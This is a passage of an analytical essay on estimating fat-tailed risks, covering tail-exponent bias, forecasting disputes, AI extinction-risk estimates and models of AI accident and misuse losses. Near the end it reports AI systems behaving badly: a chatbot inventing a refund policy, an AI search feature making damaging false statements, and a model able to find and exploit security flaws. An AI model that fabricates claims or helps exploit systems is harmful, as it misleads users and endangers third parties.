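| 0.2 | 300 | 4 times |
| 0.3 | 120 | 8 times |
| 0.5 | 36 | 32 times |

A fourfold exaggeration may be worth paying for when building a dike, but it is more awkward for an insurer. If the true α is 1.2, a 20% margin lowers the estimate to 0.96, and a loss with a finite mean appears to have an infinite one.

Gösgens and colleagues show that no estimator can offer the same protection with less bias if it uses only the k largest observations and gives the same answer whether losses are in dollars or millions of dollars. Their proof compares a tail with exponent α and a fatter one with exponent (1 - θ)α. With a probability of roughly exp(-k f(θ)), a sample from the fatter tail looks like a typical sample from the thinner one. An estimator that usually returns more than (1 - θ)α for the thinner tail will also do so for such a sample, and will therefore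 overestimate the fatter tail's exponent.

The same margin has to cover any bias from a badly chosen threshold. If the threshold is so low that the Hill estimate centres on a value 25 per cent too high, multiplying by 0.8 only brings the centre back to α. The "conservative" estimate then overstates the exponent about half the time, and the analyst sees nothing unusual.

### Averaging over uncertain exponents

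A planner can also include the uncertainty about α in the forecast. If exponents of 1 and 2 seem equally likely, the correct procedure is to calculate the probability of the event under each exponent and average the two probabilities. Using the average exponent, 1.5, would give the wrong probability.

| Multiple of the threshold | Chance with α = 1.5 | Average of the chances with α = 1 and α = 2 | Ratio |
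|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 18 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 198 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 20,000 | 50 |

At 1,000 times the threshold, the chance is 1 in 1,000 if α is 1 and 1 in a million if α is 2. The second number adds almost nothing to the average, so the forecast is about half the first, or 1 in 2,000. Farther out, the averaged tail falls with an exponent of 1.

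Giving the fatter tail less weight changes this surprisingly little. Suppose the planner puts only a 10 per cent chance on α = 1 and 90 per cent on α = 2. The event at 1,000 times the threshold then has a chance of about 1 in 9,900, whereas the average exponent, 1.9, would give 1 in 500,000.

Taleb (2012), in *How We Tend To Overestimate Powerlaw Tail Exponents*, proves the general version: far enough out, the lowest possible exponent determines how the tail behaves, however unlikely that exponent is. Uncertainty about parameters has a similar effect on a bell curve. In an example from *The Future Has Thicker Tails than the Past* (Taleb, 2011), the chance of a value above 6 rises about sevenfold if the standard deviation, instead of being known to be 1.5, is equally likely to be 1.2 or 1.8. Taleb adds that this is the probability a person unsure of the parameters should assign to the event,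 and that the event itself need not be more likely than people thought.

With real data, the exponents come with weights that depend on how well each one fits. *Bayesian Estimation of Extreme Quantiles and the Exceedance Distribution for Paretian Tails* (2025) derives the resulting average for exponentially distributed data, using a standard prior. The logarithms of Pareto data are exponential, so the same result covers a Pareto tail. If k observations exceed the threshold and the Hill estimate is α̂, the chance that the next such event exceeds x times the threshold is

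(1 + α̂ ln(x)/k)^(-k).

With 25 observations and an estimated tail exponent of 1.5, an event 1,000 times the threshold has a chance of 1 in 5,800, compared with 1 in 32,000 when using the single best estimate alone. With 100 observations, the chance is 1 in 19,000. The correction is therefore large when data are scarce and shrinks as they accumulate, as a safety margin should. If the data follow an exact Pareto law, these probabilities also match the frequencies an analyst would see over many repetitions.

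Some evidence suggests that averaging also helps with less convenient models. *Cross-validatory extreme value threshold selection and uncertainty* (2015), a paper on ocean storms, simulated 50-year records with ten observations a year and predicted the largest value over the next 100 to 100,000 years. Forecasts from single best estimates were too narrow and underpredicted the large values. Averaging did much better, although with one choice of prior it tended to overpredict them.

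The difficulty is deciding which exponents to include. The formula above averages over every positive α, including values very close to zero, so far enough out the probability it gives falls more slowly than any power law. Its mean is therefore infinite, even if the estimated exponent is 5 and is based on a thousand observations. Taleb is right that the lowest possible exponent "does not even require estimation", but someone still has to decide which exponents are possible. Including all of them makes the forecast, far enough out, nearly as useless as the estimator that always returns zero, while excluding those below 1 makes the mean finite by assumption.

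### Testing whether a power law fits

Because so much depends on the power law, it is worth testing, usually with the method that Clauset and colleagues designed. The analyst first picks the threshold above which the data look most like a power law and estimates the exponent from the data above it. The analyst then measures the largest vertical gap between the cumulative curve of the data and the fitted curve. To judge whether that gap is too big, the analyst generates a few thousand artificial samples from the fitted law, fits a new power law to each, and measures the gap again. The p-value is the share of artificial samples with a larger gap than the real data. If it is 0.1 or less, the analyst rejects the power law.

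A high p-value means only that the data don't rule out a power law. Clauset and colleagues drew artificial samples from a power law, an exponential distribution and a lognormal, in which the logarithm of size follows a bell curve. With samples of 100 or fewer, the average p-value for the power-law fit was above 0.1 for all three. They suggest a minimum of about 50 observations for estimating the exponent reliably, so with roughly 50 to 100 observations, one can estimate a power law's exponent quite well without being able to tell whether the data follow a power law.

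The choice makes little difference within the range of the data but a huge difference beyond it. The lognormal in their test, cut off below 15, illustrates the size of that difference. A Hill estimate from a large sample of it would give an α of about 1.03.

| Multiple of the threshold | True chance (lognormal) | Chance from the fitted power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 11 |
| 100 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 110 |
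| 1,000 | 1 in 72,000 | 1 in 1,200 |

A sample of 100 would typically contain about eight events beyond ten times the threshold and none beyond 100 times. The two curves almost coincide over the range where nearly all the data lie, but they differ by a factor of 60 at 1,000 times the threshold. The test is also weakest at the far end of the data, where it matters most, because both curves approach 1 there and the gap it measures has to shrink to zero.

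The second stage of the method tests whether the observed data are more probable under the power law or under a rival distribution, and whether the difference could be due to chance. Clauset and colleagues applied both stages to 24 data sets that people had described as power laws. Seventeen passed the first stage. After considering the rivals, they found only one convincing power law, the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*, and they could rule out the lognormal for only one of the 24 data sets. A power law was plausible for the sizes of wars and the death tolls of terrorist attacks, but a lognormal was equally plausible.

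More data eventually separate the candidate distributions. But *Bitcoin UTXO Values Are Heavy-Tailed but not Power-Law Distributed* (2026), which studies the sizes of unspent Bitcoin amounts, notes that with thousands of observations or more, the test will sooner or later reject any idealised distribution. We then learn little from a rejection alone. Three of the paper's four rivals to the power law also include it as a limiting case, so they always fit at least as well on the data used to fit them. The paper therefore compares the candidates on data not used for fitting.

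Data can also pass a power-law test because they pool different sources. In *The power law in human mobility is a mixture artifact* (2026), the distances that individual people travelled failed the test 53 per cent of the time, while samples of the same size drawn from many people at once failed only 17 per cent of the time. Mixing people whose tails had different shapes had produced something that resembled a power law. The same could happen in any record that pools unlike events, such as software failures and criminal attacks.

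### A study of cyber catastrophes

*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) applies the whole practitioners' method to a question close to AI risk. Insurers fear a cyber event that hits thousands of clients at once, but there have been very few large ones. The paper builds on a list of 24 catastrophes in about 30 years, only six of them in the last decade. It uses smaller events of the same kind to learn about the catastrophes. These "cyber kittens" are incidents with at least two victims and losses below $1 billion.

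Henderson and colleagues used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 into one-off losses and losses that belonged to a shared event. This produced over 150 multi-victim events from more than 5,000 claims. A manual check of 300 of those claims found four errors. The claims didn't show the full economic loss, because insurers don't cover the part below the deductible or above the policy limit, so the researchers used the number of victims as a proxy and gave each claim more weight in years with fewer claims. The proxy is rough, but all four of the period's billion-dollar catastrophes (MOVEit, Change Healthcare, CDK Global and CrowdStrike) were among the ten events with the most victims.

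The power law passed the test with a p-value of 0.524, and its fitted density exponent was 1.74. Henderson and colleagues then resampled their events 10,000 times, refitted the law each time, and calculated how often to expect events larger than MOVEit, the largest in the data. For the worst case, they set the MOVEit loss at $2 billion.

| Size relative to MOVEit | Loss at $2 billion for MOVEit | Average return period (years) | Standard deviation (years) |
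|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 billion | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| 10 | $20 billion | 27.8 | 40.2 |
| 100 | $200 billion | 205.9 | 621.0 |
| 250 | $500 billion | 474.1 | 1,904.4 |
| 1,000 | $2 trillion | 906.1 | 4,486.4 |

They conclude that a $200 billion loss about every two centuries would be massive but bearable. Five natural disasters in the last 20 years each cost more than $100 billion, and two of them cost more than $200 billion.

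The comparison is less reassuring once the exponent is in the right notation. A density exponent of 1.74 means a tail exponent of 0.74, and the fitted law has an infinite mean. An event ten times larger is only 5.5 times rarer, so each tenfold step up in size adds 1.8 times as much expected loss as the step before. A premium has to cover the expected loss, and under this law the $200 billion event is nowhere near the end of it. (One printed formula has 10^(-1.74) where it should have 10^(-0.74). The answer beside it, 0.183, belongs to the correct version, so the slip does no harm to the results.)

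*Cyber Risk Taxonomies* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2024), which studied dollar losses from cyber events between 2008 and 2021, describes an infinite mean as typical of the field. Still, 0.74 is the exponent for the number of victims, not for dollar losses. If losses grew only as the 0.7 power of the number of victims, the exponent for losses would be 0.74/0.7, or about 1.06, and the mean would be finite. Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that the loss per record falls as data breaches get bigger. So whether cyber losses have a finite mean could depend on how dollar losses grow with the number of victims, which the claims data can't determine precisely.

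The 206-year figure is also flawed because it averages return periods instead of yearly probabilities. Suppose two equally good fits give return periods of 50 and 1,000 years. The average return period is 525 years, but the average yearly probability is 1.05 per cent, which corresponds to a return period of 95 years. Averaging return periods gives a longer answer whenever the fits differ, because the most optimistic fits dominate the average. A standard deviation three times the mean suggests that a few very optimistic fits did so here. Extrapolating from the 4.2 years for a MOVEit-sized event with the fitted exponent gives about 130 years. The averaging error therefore understates the risk, which is a problem for a paper meant to bound the worst case.

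The table can also be checked against history. If the MOVEit loss is valued at $1 billion, the list of past catastrophes contains nine events at least ten times larger in 28 years, while the table implies about one. If such events occurred at the table's rate throughout, the chance of seeing nine or more would be about one in a million. Henderson and colleagues notice the mismatch and reply that 82 per cent of the losses on the list fell between 1998 and 2004, and that only one event since 2005 was ten times larger than the CrowdStrike loss of $1.7 billion. They may well be right, but that would mean the frequency of giant cyber losses changed greatly within three decades, and a forecast of one event in 206 years assumes that the frequency stays constant for much longer than that.

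As the theory would predict, both the lognormal and a power law with an exponential cutoff fitted slightly better than the pure power law, though not significantly so. Henderson and colleagues kept the pure power law, which the data did not rule out, because they wanted a worst case rather than the best fit. This is defensible as a precaution, since both alternatives have thinner tails.

The authors also have a commercial interest in the answer. Envelop Risk, a reinsurance underwriter specialising in cyber, lists co-author John Wingate as its chief technology officer, and two of the people thanked in the paper are executives there. A second co-author is a catastrophe modeller at the same firm, according to The Org's *Anton Solomko, PhD*. The paper argues that cyber is a more acceptable risk to insure than people think, a conclusion that favours the firm's business. This doesn't make the fit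 wrong, but the claims data are confidential, so outsiders can't simply rerun the analysis. Other insurers should repeat it on their own data, as the authors request.

### What carries the extrapolation

The margin θ and the average over exponents both protect well against an unlucky sample from a tail whose shape is known, but not against a tail that changes shape beyond the data. The goodness-of-fit test can't detect such a change. The key assumption in the cyber study is that the exponent found among events up to the size of MOVEit still holds for events 100 times larger.

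When several distributions fit, Clauset and colleagues recommend looking for a mechanism, or another non-statistical argument, that favours one of them. Henderson and colleagues point out that companies depend on one another through shared software and supply chains, and that networks often produce power laws. This is a sensible reason to expect a fat tail, but it doesn't establish the value 0.74 or how far the power law extends. It must stop somewhere, because victims can't outnumber the firms on the network.

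They also point to other hazards that follow power laws, chiefly earthquakes. But in the tests by Clauset and colleagues, the pure power law failed outright for Californian earthquakes, and a version with an exponential cutoff fitted far better. Cyber losses may have a cutoff as well. During the NotPetya attack of 2017, companies that heard the news switched off their computers before the malware reached them. Reactions like that would stop the largest attacks from growing as smaller ones do, unless an attack spread too fast for anyone to react.

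Recorded losses also seem to be changing over time. Malavasi and colleagues had to raise the threshold for their tail from $65,000 for 2008–2012 to $456,000 for 2017–2021, because typical reported losses had grown so much. Anyone who relies on the 206-year figure therefore needs a reason from outside the 150 events to believe that the exponent and the rate are constant.

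## Whether forecasters' judgement can stand in for data

If past events can't show how likely more extreme ones are, people with good judgement might still be able to estimate it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has spent decades looking for such people through forecasting tournaments, in which organisers score the probabilities participants give for yes-or-no questions that will soon be resolved. He calls the best performers superforecasters. He and Taleb have argued in the *International Journal of Forecasting* about whether this skill is any use against catastrophes.

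### The quarrel over point forecasts

The argument began early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when many research groups published single-number forecasts of its course. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) replied that such forecasts are unscientific even when they turn out to be right. They estimated that the tail exponent of pandemic deaths is below 1, which means there is no finite mean to forecast. In practice, they would treat any variable with an exponent of 2.5 or less as unforecastable.

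Part of the trouble is that exponential growth turns a modest error about the growth rate into a large error about the number of cases. An outbreak that doubles every three days grows about a million-fold in 60 days, while one that doubles every four days grows about 33,000-fold, a 32-fold difference. If the growth rate follows an exponential distribution, the number of cases follows a power law.

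In passing, Taleb and his co-authors also called superforecasting a "masquerade" in the paper. They think the answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether deaths will pass some threshold, are useless for managing risk, and tournaments mostly score questions of this kind.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers answered in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) that they had never tried to estimate tails. The US intelligence community sponsored their tournaments to improve analysts' answers to geopolitical questions that would resolve soon. The question writers chose events they judged to be between 10 and 90 per cent likely, because nobody can show much skill on a question whose answer is almost certain.

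The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. On more than 400 of these questions over four years, Tetlock's team had scores 25 to 70 per cent lower than those of its competitors, which included a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

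### Probability and expected harm

Taleb's main objection doesn't depend on whether the forecasters are any good. Let K be some level of harm, such as a million deaths. The expected harm from events above K is

K × P(X > K) + ∫ P(X > x) dx, with the integral running from K to infinity.

The first term counts every event above K as if it caused exactly K of harm. The integral adds the harm beyond K. Forecasters' answers to a tournament question about K supply only the probability in the first term.

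For a Pareto tail with α above 1, the integral equals the first term divided by α - 1, so the total is again twice the first term when α is 2 and six times the first term when α is 1.2.

Suppose forecasters are exactly right that there is a 1 per cent chance of an epidemic next year that kills more than a million people. The first term is then 10,000 expected deaths, but the total depends on α.

| α | Expected deaths with no ceiling | Expected deaths if an epidemic can kill at most 8 billion |
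|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 1.5 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 1.2 | 60,000 | 52,000 |
| 1 | infinite | 100,000 |
| 0.8 | infinite | 260,000 |

Even with the ceiling, knowing the probability exactly would still leave the expected harm uncertain by a factor of 13. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, gives the example of Morgan Stanley, which tried in 2007 to protect itself against a collapse in property prices. Its positions would gain from a mild fall and lose heavily from a severe one. The bank correctly predicted that prices would fall, but it lost money because the fall was severe.

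So far Taleb is plainly right, but Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) go too far in *The Probability Conflation*, their reply to Tetlock, when they claim that someone who is good at predicting the probability has no information about the expected harm. For a Pareto tail, expected harm is proportional to the probability as long as α stays the same. If a forecaster correctly raises the estimated chance of a pandemic from 1 to 10 per cent, the expected harm rises tenfold, even if nobody knows what it was to begin with.

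Taleb replies that the probability of an event and the expected harm from it can move in opposite directions, and his 2019 paper gives an example from option pricing. When the spread parameter of a lognormal quantity rises from 1 to 4 and its mean stays fixed, the chance of exceeding the mean falls from 31 to 2 per cent, while the expected payoff from outcomes above the mean rises from 69 to 98 per cent of the mean. But the example needs a fixed mean. A market price can supply one for a share, but pandemic deaths have no equivalent. If a Pareto tail gets fatter above a fixed minimum, the probability and the expected harm both rise.

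The 2023 paper also proves that a small error in a probability can mean an infinite error in the size of the event. The proof treats the probability as uncertain and derives the event size for each possible value. The result is correct, but it holds only if the forecaster gives substantial weight to probabilities very close to zero. If a forecaster instead puts the chance at 1 per cent, give or take 0.3 percentage points, the uncertainty raises the average event size by only about 14 per cent under the paper's own assumptions, with α at 0.8.

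Forecasters might also supply the integral by answering questions about many thresholds. If deaths are capped at 8 billion, 13 questions would cover the range reasonably well, with thresholds starting at one million deaths and doubling each time. Taleb objects that copying an open-ended payoff would take an infinite series of yes-or-no bets, but the cap means this payoff is not open-ended. Tetlock and his co-authors accept that tail risks call for something like this. They suggest asking forecasters for whole distributions and using a scoring rule that severely penalizes forecasters who gave a tiny probability to an event that then happens.

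Nobody can score the later questions in such a series, because they concern events that almost never occur. When α is 1, each doubling of the threshold adds the same amount to the expected harm, so these questions matter as much as the earlier ones. The dispute about payoffs then becomes a dispute about whether people can estimate very small probabilities.

### How far the skill extends

Tetlock and colleagues expect the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer. They also concede that neither they nor their critics know how rare events must be before the methods stop helping.

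Their rough figures for forecasting skill show one reason to expect this. When superforecasters catch half of the events that happen, they also raise false alarms for 16 per cent of those that don't, compared with 31 per cent for ordinary forecasters. If half of the events happen, 76 per cent of superforecasters' alarms are correct, compared with 62 per cent of ordinary forecasters'. If both groups kept the same skill on events with a chance of 1 in 10,000, which is a generous assumption, about one superforecaster alarm in 3,200 would be correct, compared with one in 6,200 for ordinary forecasters. Superforecasters' alarms would still be correct about twice as often, but nearly all the alarms a government acted on would be false.

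Errors in very small probabilities also barely affect the Brier score. A forecaster who gives a 1-in-10,000 event a probability of zero scores, on average, only one hundred-millionth of a point worse than one who gives the correct probability. Taleb and colleagues treat exceedance probabilities as the one thing about a fat tail that people can forecast, because the absolute errors are small. But a planner needs to distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100, a hundredfold difference that amounts to less than one percentage point.

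Tetlock's better argument is that forecasters can help by spotting early warnings. Minor naval clashes in the South China Sea are common enough to forecast and score, and they might precede a war between China and the United States. There were also many warning signs of COVID-19 in late 2019. Tetlock asks what a prudent president would have done after raising their estimate of the chance of a pandemic from 1 to 10 per cent, especially if the briefers had a proven record. Taleb and colleagues ask in return whether refining the chance of a South China Sea conflict from 15 to 17 per cent would make any practical difference. It probably wouldn't, but that is a much smaller change than the one in Tetlock's example.

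Early warnings seem useful for deciding when to look harder. But turning them into a probability of war requires knowing how often minor clashes lead to major wars, and there are very few cases to learn from. Tetlock replies that governments can't prepare for every threat at once, so anyone who sets priorities relies on such probabilities anyway, including people who invoke the precautionary principle.

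### Extinction as a yes-or-no question

Taleb's argument is a poor fit for estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, though people often apply it to them. When the threshold K is the death of everyone alive, no larger death toll is possible, so the integral is zero and expected deaths are the world's population times the probability of extinction.

Taleb does say that one can treat death tolls as open-ended in practice, because their ceiling is so remote. This is sensible for a threshold of a million deaths, but extinction is the ceiling. Even for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the harm can exceed the threshold by a factor of ten at most. (Someone who also counts all the people who would never be born will put a far higher value on preventing extinction. That value comes from an ethical judgement, though, and a better estimate of α wouldn't change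 it.)

For extinction, the probability is what matters, and nobody has a good way to estimate it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters spent months trying to change one another's minds. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) reports that the AI experts' median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent. The AI experts also disagreed widely among themselves, with the middle half of their estimates running from 0.25 to 12 per cent.

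### What the scored forecasts show

Nobody can score those extinction estimates, but some of the same people's short-range forecasts can now be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) covers 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent. The worst miss was AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, to which superforecasters had given 2.3 per cent and experts 8.6 per cent.

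Across all 38 questions, which also dealt with climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters didn't beat a rule that predicts no change, partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen. The same rule would give every unprecedented catastrophe a probability of zero, and would score very well until one happened. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasters, but it didn't clearly beat a rule that extended the current trend.

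The most important result for extinction estimates is that participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. The accurate forecasters didn't agree on a low or a high number, so their accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. The next large batch of questions doesn't resolve until 2030.

More recent forecasts of AI capabilities have also been too low. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own as a member of an expert forecasting panel. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80 per cent reliability, software tasks that take a person three hours. AI reached that level in April. In a December 2024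 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that top forecasters had that summer put the chance of this happening within the year at 5 per cent.

The superforecasters' errors about how soon AI would become capable are weak evidence that their 0.38 per cent is also too low. That estimate runs to 2100, so it matters less whether a given ability arrives in 2026 or 2035, and they could be wrong about when AI becomes capable without being wrong about what it would then do. Most forecasters were also right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now. But the errors do weaken the usual reason for preferring superforecasters to experts, which is the superforecasters' record.

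AI systems may soon do much of this forecasting. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from chance. Cheap AI forecasts make it practical to ask thousands of questions about early warnings, but the number of catastrophes to score forecasts against stays the same. Alexander also notes that researchers don't yet know how the bots' skill declines on less ordinary questions.

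### The case against using the numbers at all

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore probabilities of extinction from AI, for reasons that have little to do with fat tails. They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic: counting similar past cases, deriving it from a theory, or pointing to the forecaster's record.

Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, and physics relates an asteroid's size to the damage it would do, so it is reasonable to extrapolate to impacts that nobody has seen. For AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and they don't think any theory does either. This seems right to me, judging by the tournament, where participants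 mostly gave informal arguments for their numbers and few changed their minds.

Their argument about track records is more original, but partly wrong. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1 per cent. Showing that the first is better would take about 100 million forecasts with a logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that systematic overestimation of tail risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

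Those numbers are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck on ordinary events far outweighs the difference between them. If both answer the same questions, roughly 100,000 are enough, or about 1,000 if every question concerns an event with a true chance below 1 per cent. Gross exaggeration can be detected with even fewer. If someone gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 300 independent disasters, their forecasts imply that about three will happen, with only a 5 per cent chance that none will. If the true chances are one in a million, almost certainly none will happen. But this record would help us judge a forecast of extinction from AI only if the disasters were similar enough to it, and we lack similar cases.

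Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates upwards, because a forecaster with a wide range of plausible values does best to report one near the top. A forecaster torn equally between 1 in 100 and 1 in a million should indeed say about 1 in 200, but this is the correct average for someone that uncertain, not a bias. The same was true for a planner unsure of the tail exponent. Their worry about who takes part is harder to dismiss, since people who already fear AI may be more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting.

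Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that the harm of extinction is clear, but they deny that anyone knows its probability. Taleb's objection is almost the opposite, that even a correct probability doesn't tell anyone the expected harm. A sound theory of how AI systems escape human control would answer Narayanan and Kapoor, but it wouldn't answer Taleb about smaller AI disasters, which could kill anywhere from ten people to ten million.

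They do see a use for forecasts of AI milestones, which resolve soon enough to build a track record. They also advise anyone who insists on using extinction estimates to prefer the forecasting experts' estimates to the AI experts'. The milestone forecasts scored since then give little support to that preference.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't restrict AI development because of these numbers, since those who want to limit people's freedom have to justify their estimates. One can accept that burden of proof without thinking the risk is small. But Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is a judgement about the same probability they say nobody can estimate.

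## Whether harms from AI failures and misuse have fat tails

The expected harm from an AI disaster short of extinction depends on the tail exponent, and nobody seems to have published an exponent fitted to losses from AI. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), bases its loss sizes on scenarios because systematic claims histories for agents don't exist yet. Most of the evidence is therefore indirect, and it differs between accidents and deliberate misuse.

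### Accidents that grow until something stops them

Suppose an AI agent enters a wrong figure, other systems act on it, and the harm grows by a constant percentage every hour until someone intervenes. Let g be the rate at which the harm grows and h the rate at which people stop such errors. The chance that an error is still running after t hours is e^(-ht), and by then the harm is e^(gt) times its original size. Combining the two gives

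P(X > x) = x^(-h/g), where x is a multiple of the original harm.

The tail exponent α is therefore h/g, the rate at which people catch errors divided by the rate at which the harm grows. If the harm doubles every hour and people catch half of the remaining errors every hour, α is 1, and the harm from 1 error in 1,000 grows at least a thousandfold. If the harm doubles every half hour and people still catch errors at the same rate, α drops to 0.5, and the harm from about 1 error in 32 grows that much. Faster automation makes the tail fatter unless detection speeds up by the same factor.

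An accident can also grow in steps, as safeguards fail one after another. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) models nuclear accidents as cascades of this kind. Depending on its settings, the model produces a finite mean and variance, a finite mean alone, or neither. In a simplified version, the harm grows tenfold whenever a safeguard fails, and every safeguard stops the same share of the accidents that reach it. α is then 2 if that share is 99%, 1 if it is 90%, and 0.7 if it is 80%. The mean is therefore finite only if each safeguard stops more than 90% of the accidents that reach it.

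In practice, safeguards may get stronger as accidents get bigger. An operator who ignores a small fault will probably shut down a plant that is on fire. If safeguards do strengthen in this way, the distribution of harm has a thinner tail than a power law.

*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) analyses systems close to a tipping point, where small random fluctuations can produce extreme outcomes. For example, suppose each failure in a chain sets off R further failures on average. When R is below 1, the chain dies out after an average of 1/(1 - R) failures, which is 2 when R is 0.5 and 100 when R is 0.99. Now let R vary from day to day, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The chance that a day's average chain length exceeds x is then 1/x, a power law with an α of 1. No single failure has to be unusual to produce this fat tail, as long as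 the system sometimes drifts close to the threshold at R = 1. Nobody knows how close real networks of AI agents are to such a threshold.

### One defect copied across many users

A flawed update from an AI developer reaches every customer at once, whereas a careless clerk makes mistakes in only one office. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that over 80 per cent of deployments depend on models from three providers, so a defect in one provider's models could affect thousands of insured firms together.

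Suppose 800 firms are split equally among three AI providers, and each firm has a 1 per cent chance of a serious AI failure in a given year. On average, eight firms fail each year. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least 25 firms fail in the same year is about one in a million. If the failures instead come from the providers, each of which has a 1 per cent chance per year of a defect that hits all its clients, the average is still eight, but there is a 3 per cent chance that at least 266 firms fail together.

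This is a correlated loss, though not strictly a fat tail, because it can't exceed the number of clients multiplied by what each has at stake. The distribution has a lump near this maximum instead of the long slope of a power law. A curve fitted to years without a shared defect would miss the lump, but someone with the client lists could work out roughly where it is.

The amount each client has at stake can itself have a fat tail. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, found that the number of personal identities lost in a data breach follows a power law with an exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1. They attribute this to the sizes of organisations. The number of organisations larger than size S falls roughly as 1/S, and the largest possible breach grows as S^1.3, because bigger organisations hold disproportionately more data. Together these give an exponent of 1/1.3,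 or 0.77, which is within the margin of error. If AI agents leaked or deleted whatever data their organisations had stored, the losses would probably have much the same tail, even if the mistakes themselves were all alike.

### Attackers who look for the largest effect

Unlike accidents, which strike more or less at random, attackers choose their targets. This makes very large losses more likely but doesn't change α. If an attacker compares ten possible targets and hits the one that would suffer most, a very large loss is about ten times as likely as it would be with a random target. The increase is about tenfold at every large size, so the line on the logarithmic graph moves up but keeps the same slope.

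AI can make that search much wider. Trout and colleagues describe Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic unveiled in April 2026 that could find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. A flaw in widely used software is also a shared defect, and an attacker can choose when to exploit it.

The tail exponent can change when attackers plan for longer to do more damage. Aaron Clauset, Maxwell Young and Kristian Gleditsch studied more than 10,000 deadly terrorist attacks and found a tail exponent of about 1.4. They suggest that longer planning lets terrorists kill exponentially more people but also gives the authorities more time to discover the plot. The formula for a spreading error also applies here, where g is the rate at which the death toll grows with planning time and h is the rate at which the authorities foil plots.

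If AI let attackers plan twice as fast and detection stayed the same, α would fall from 1.4 to 0.7. An attack 100 times larger would then be 25 times rarer, instead of about 630 times rarer. AI could also help the authorities find plots sooner, which would raise h and thin the tail. There is no good evidence yet on which effect is larger.

Some weapons, such as computer worms and pathogens, spread on their own. If AI helped someone start an epidemic, the death toll would depend mostly on how epidemics spread. Taleb and his co-authors estimate that the tail exponent for pandemic deaths is below 1. By helping to start epidemics, AI would make them more frequent, even if it didn't change their severity.

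Recent reports of misuse mostly concern frequency. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel. Intelligent Insurer's *Resilience data reveals AI's real impact on cyber insurance losses* (2026) reports that AI's clearest effect on claims so far has been more convincing social engineering (tricking people into handing over money or access), and that autonomous attacks have mattered less. A rise in frequency gives us no information about α, but it is still bad news. If attacks become twice as frequent and their sizes keep the same distribution, every return period halves, including that of the worst attacks.

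### Whether the worst losses are growing

Trout and colleagues claim to see "Signs of Thickening Tails" in the severity of AI harms, and their main evidence is a sequence of cases. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, which the airline then had to honour. In 2025 Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, was suing Google over false statements by Google's AI search feature, which had allegedly cost Wolf River tens of millions of dollars in contracts. By 2026 a growing number of families were suing AI companies over deaths, and Trout and colleagues think each case could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

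The largest loss tends to grow with the number of incidents even if the tail stays the same, so a rising record isn't enough to show that the tail is changing. By the report's index, incidents involving the most advanced AI systems roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025. Four years at that pace would give 16 times as many incidents a year. The worst incident in a year would then typically be 16 times as large if α is 1, and about 50 times as large if α is 0.7.

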